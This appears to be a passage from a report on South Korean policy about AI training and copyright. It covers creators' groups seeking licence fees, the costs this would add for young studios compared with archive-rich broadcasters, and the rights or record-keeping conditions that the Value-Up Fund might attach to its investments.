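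Creators' organisations are also willing to sell licences. At an emergency meeting on 11 September, a council of these organisations rejected any exemption for AI training but discussed licence prices and a contract between the music association and a generative AI company, according to Asia Economy's *Creators' Groups Call for Copyright Protection Principles in AI Training*.

Stricter rules would favour the companies in the Value-Up Fund's remit that own a lot of IP over the young ones that mainly use AI. If developers had to pay for training material and raised their prices by 10 percent as a result, a studio that spends 500 million won on AI tokens, about as much as the makers of *Steelay* did, would pay another 50 million. A new studio would have no archive to license to offset this, while an old broadcaster with the same token bill might earn several times the extra 50 million by licensing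 its archive.

### What the Value-Up Fund could require

In January 2026, officials promised an AI content fund and support for joint projects between IP owners and AI companies. The AI and IP part of the Value-Up Fund, announced six months later, closely fits that description. Any conditions it sets on rights, consent or labelling would appear in the call for proposals and in the agreements between its managers and investors. Whatever those conditions are, copyright law and the AI Basic Act apply to the companies it backs.

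Rights holders would welcome a rule that companies may use only models trained with the owners' consent. But few studios could prove they had followed it, because a small Korean customer has little power to make foreign suppliers of video generators reveal their training data. The rule could exclude most of the AI films made so far.

Requiring records of human work would be easier. A studio could keep its scripts, character drawings and edited files, and list the AI tools it used and each tool's terms for commercial use. A manager who wants to sell a stake later has reason to ask for these records anyway, because the next buyer will want to know which parts of the work competitors are free to copy.
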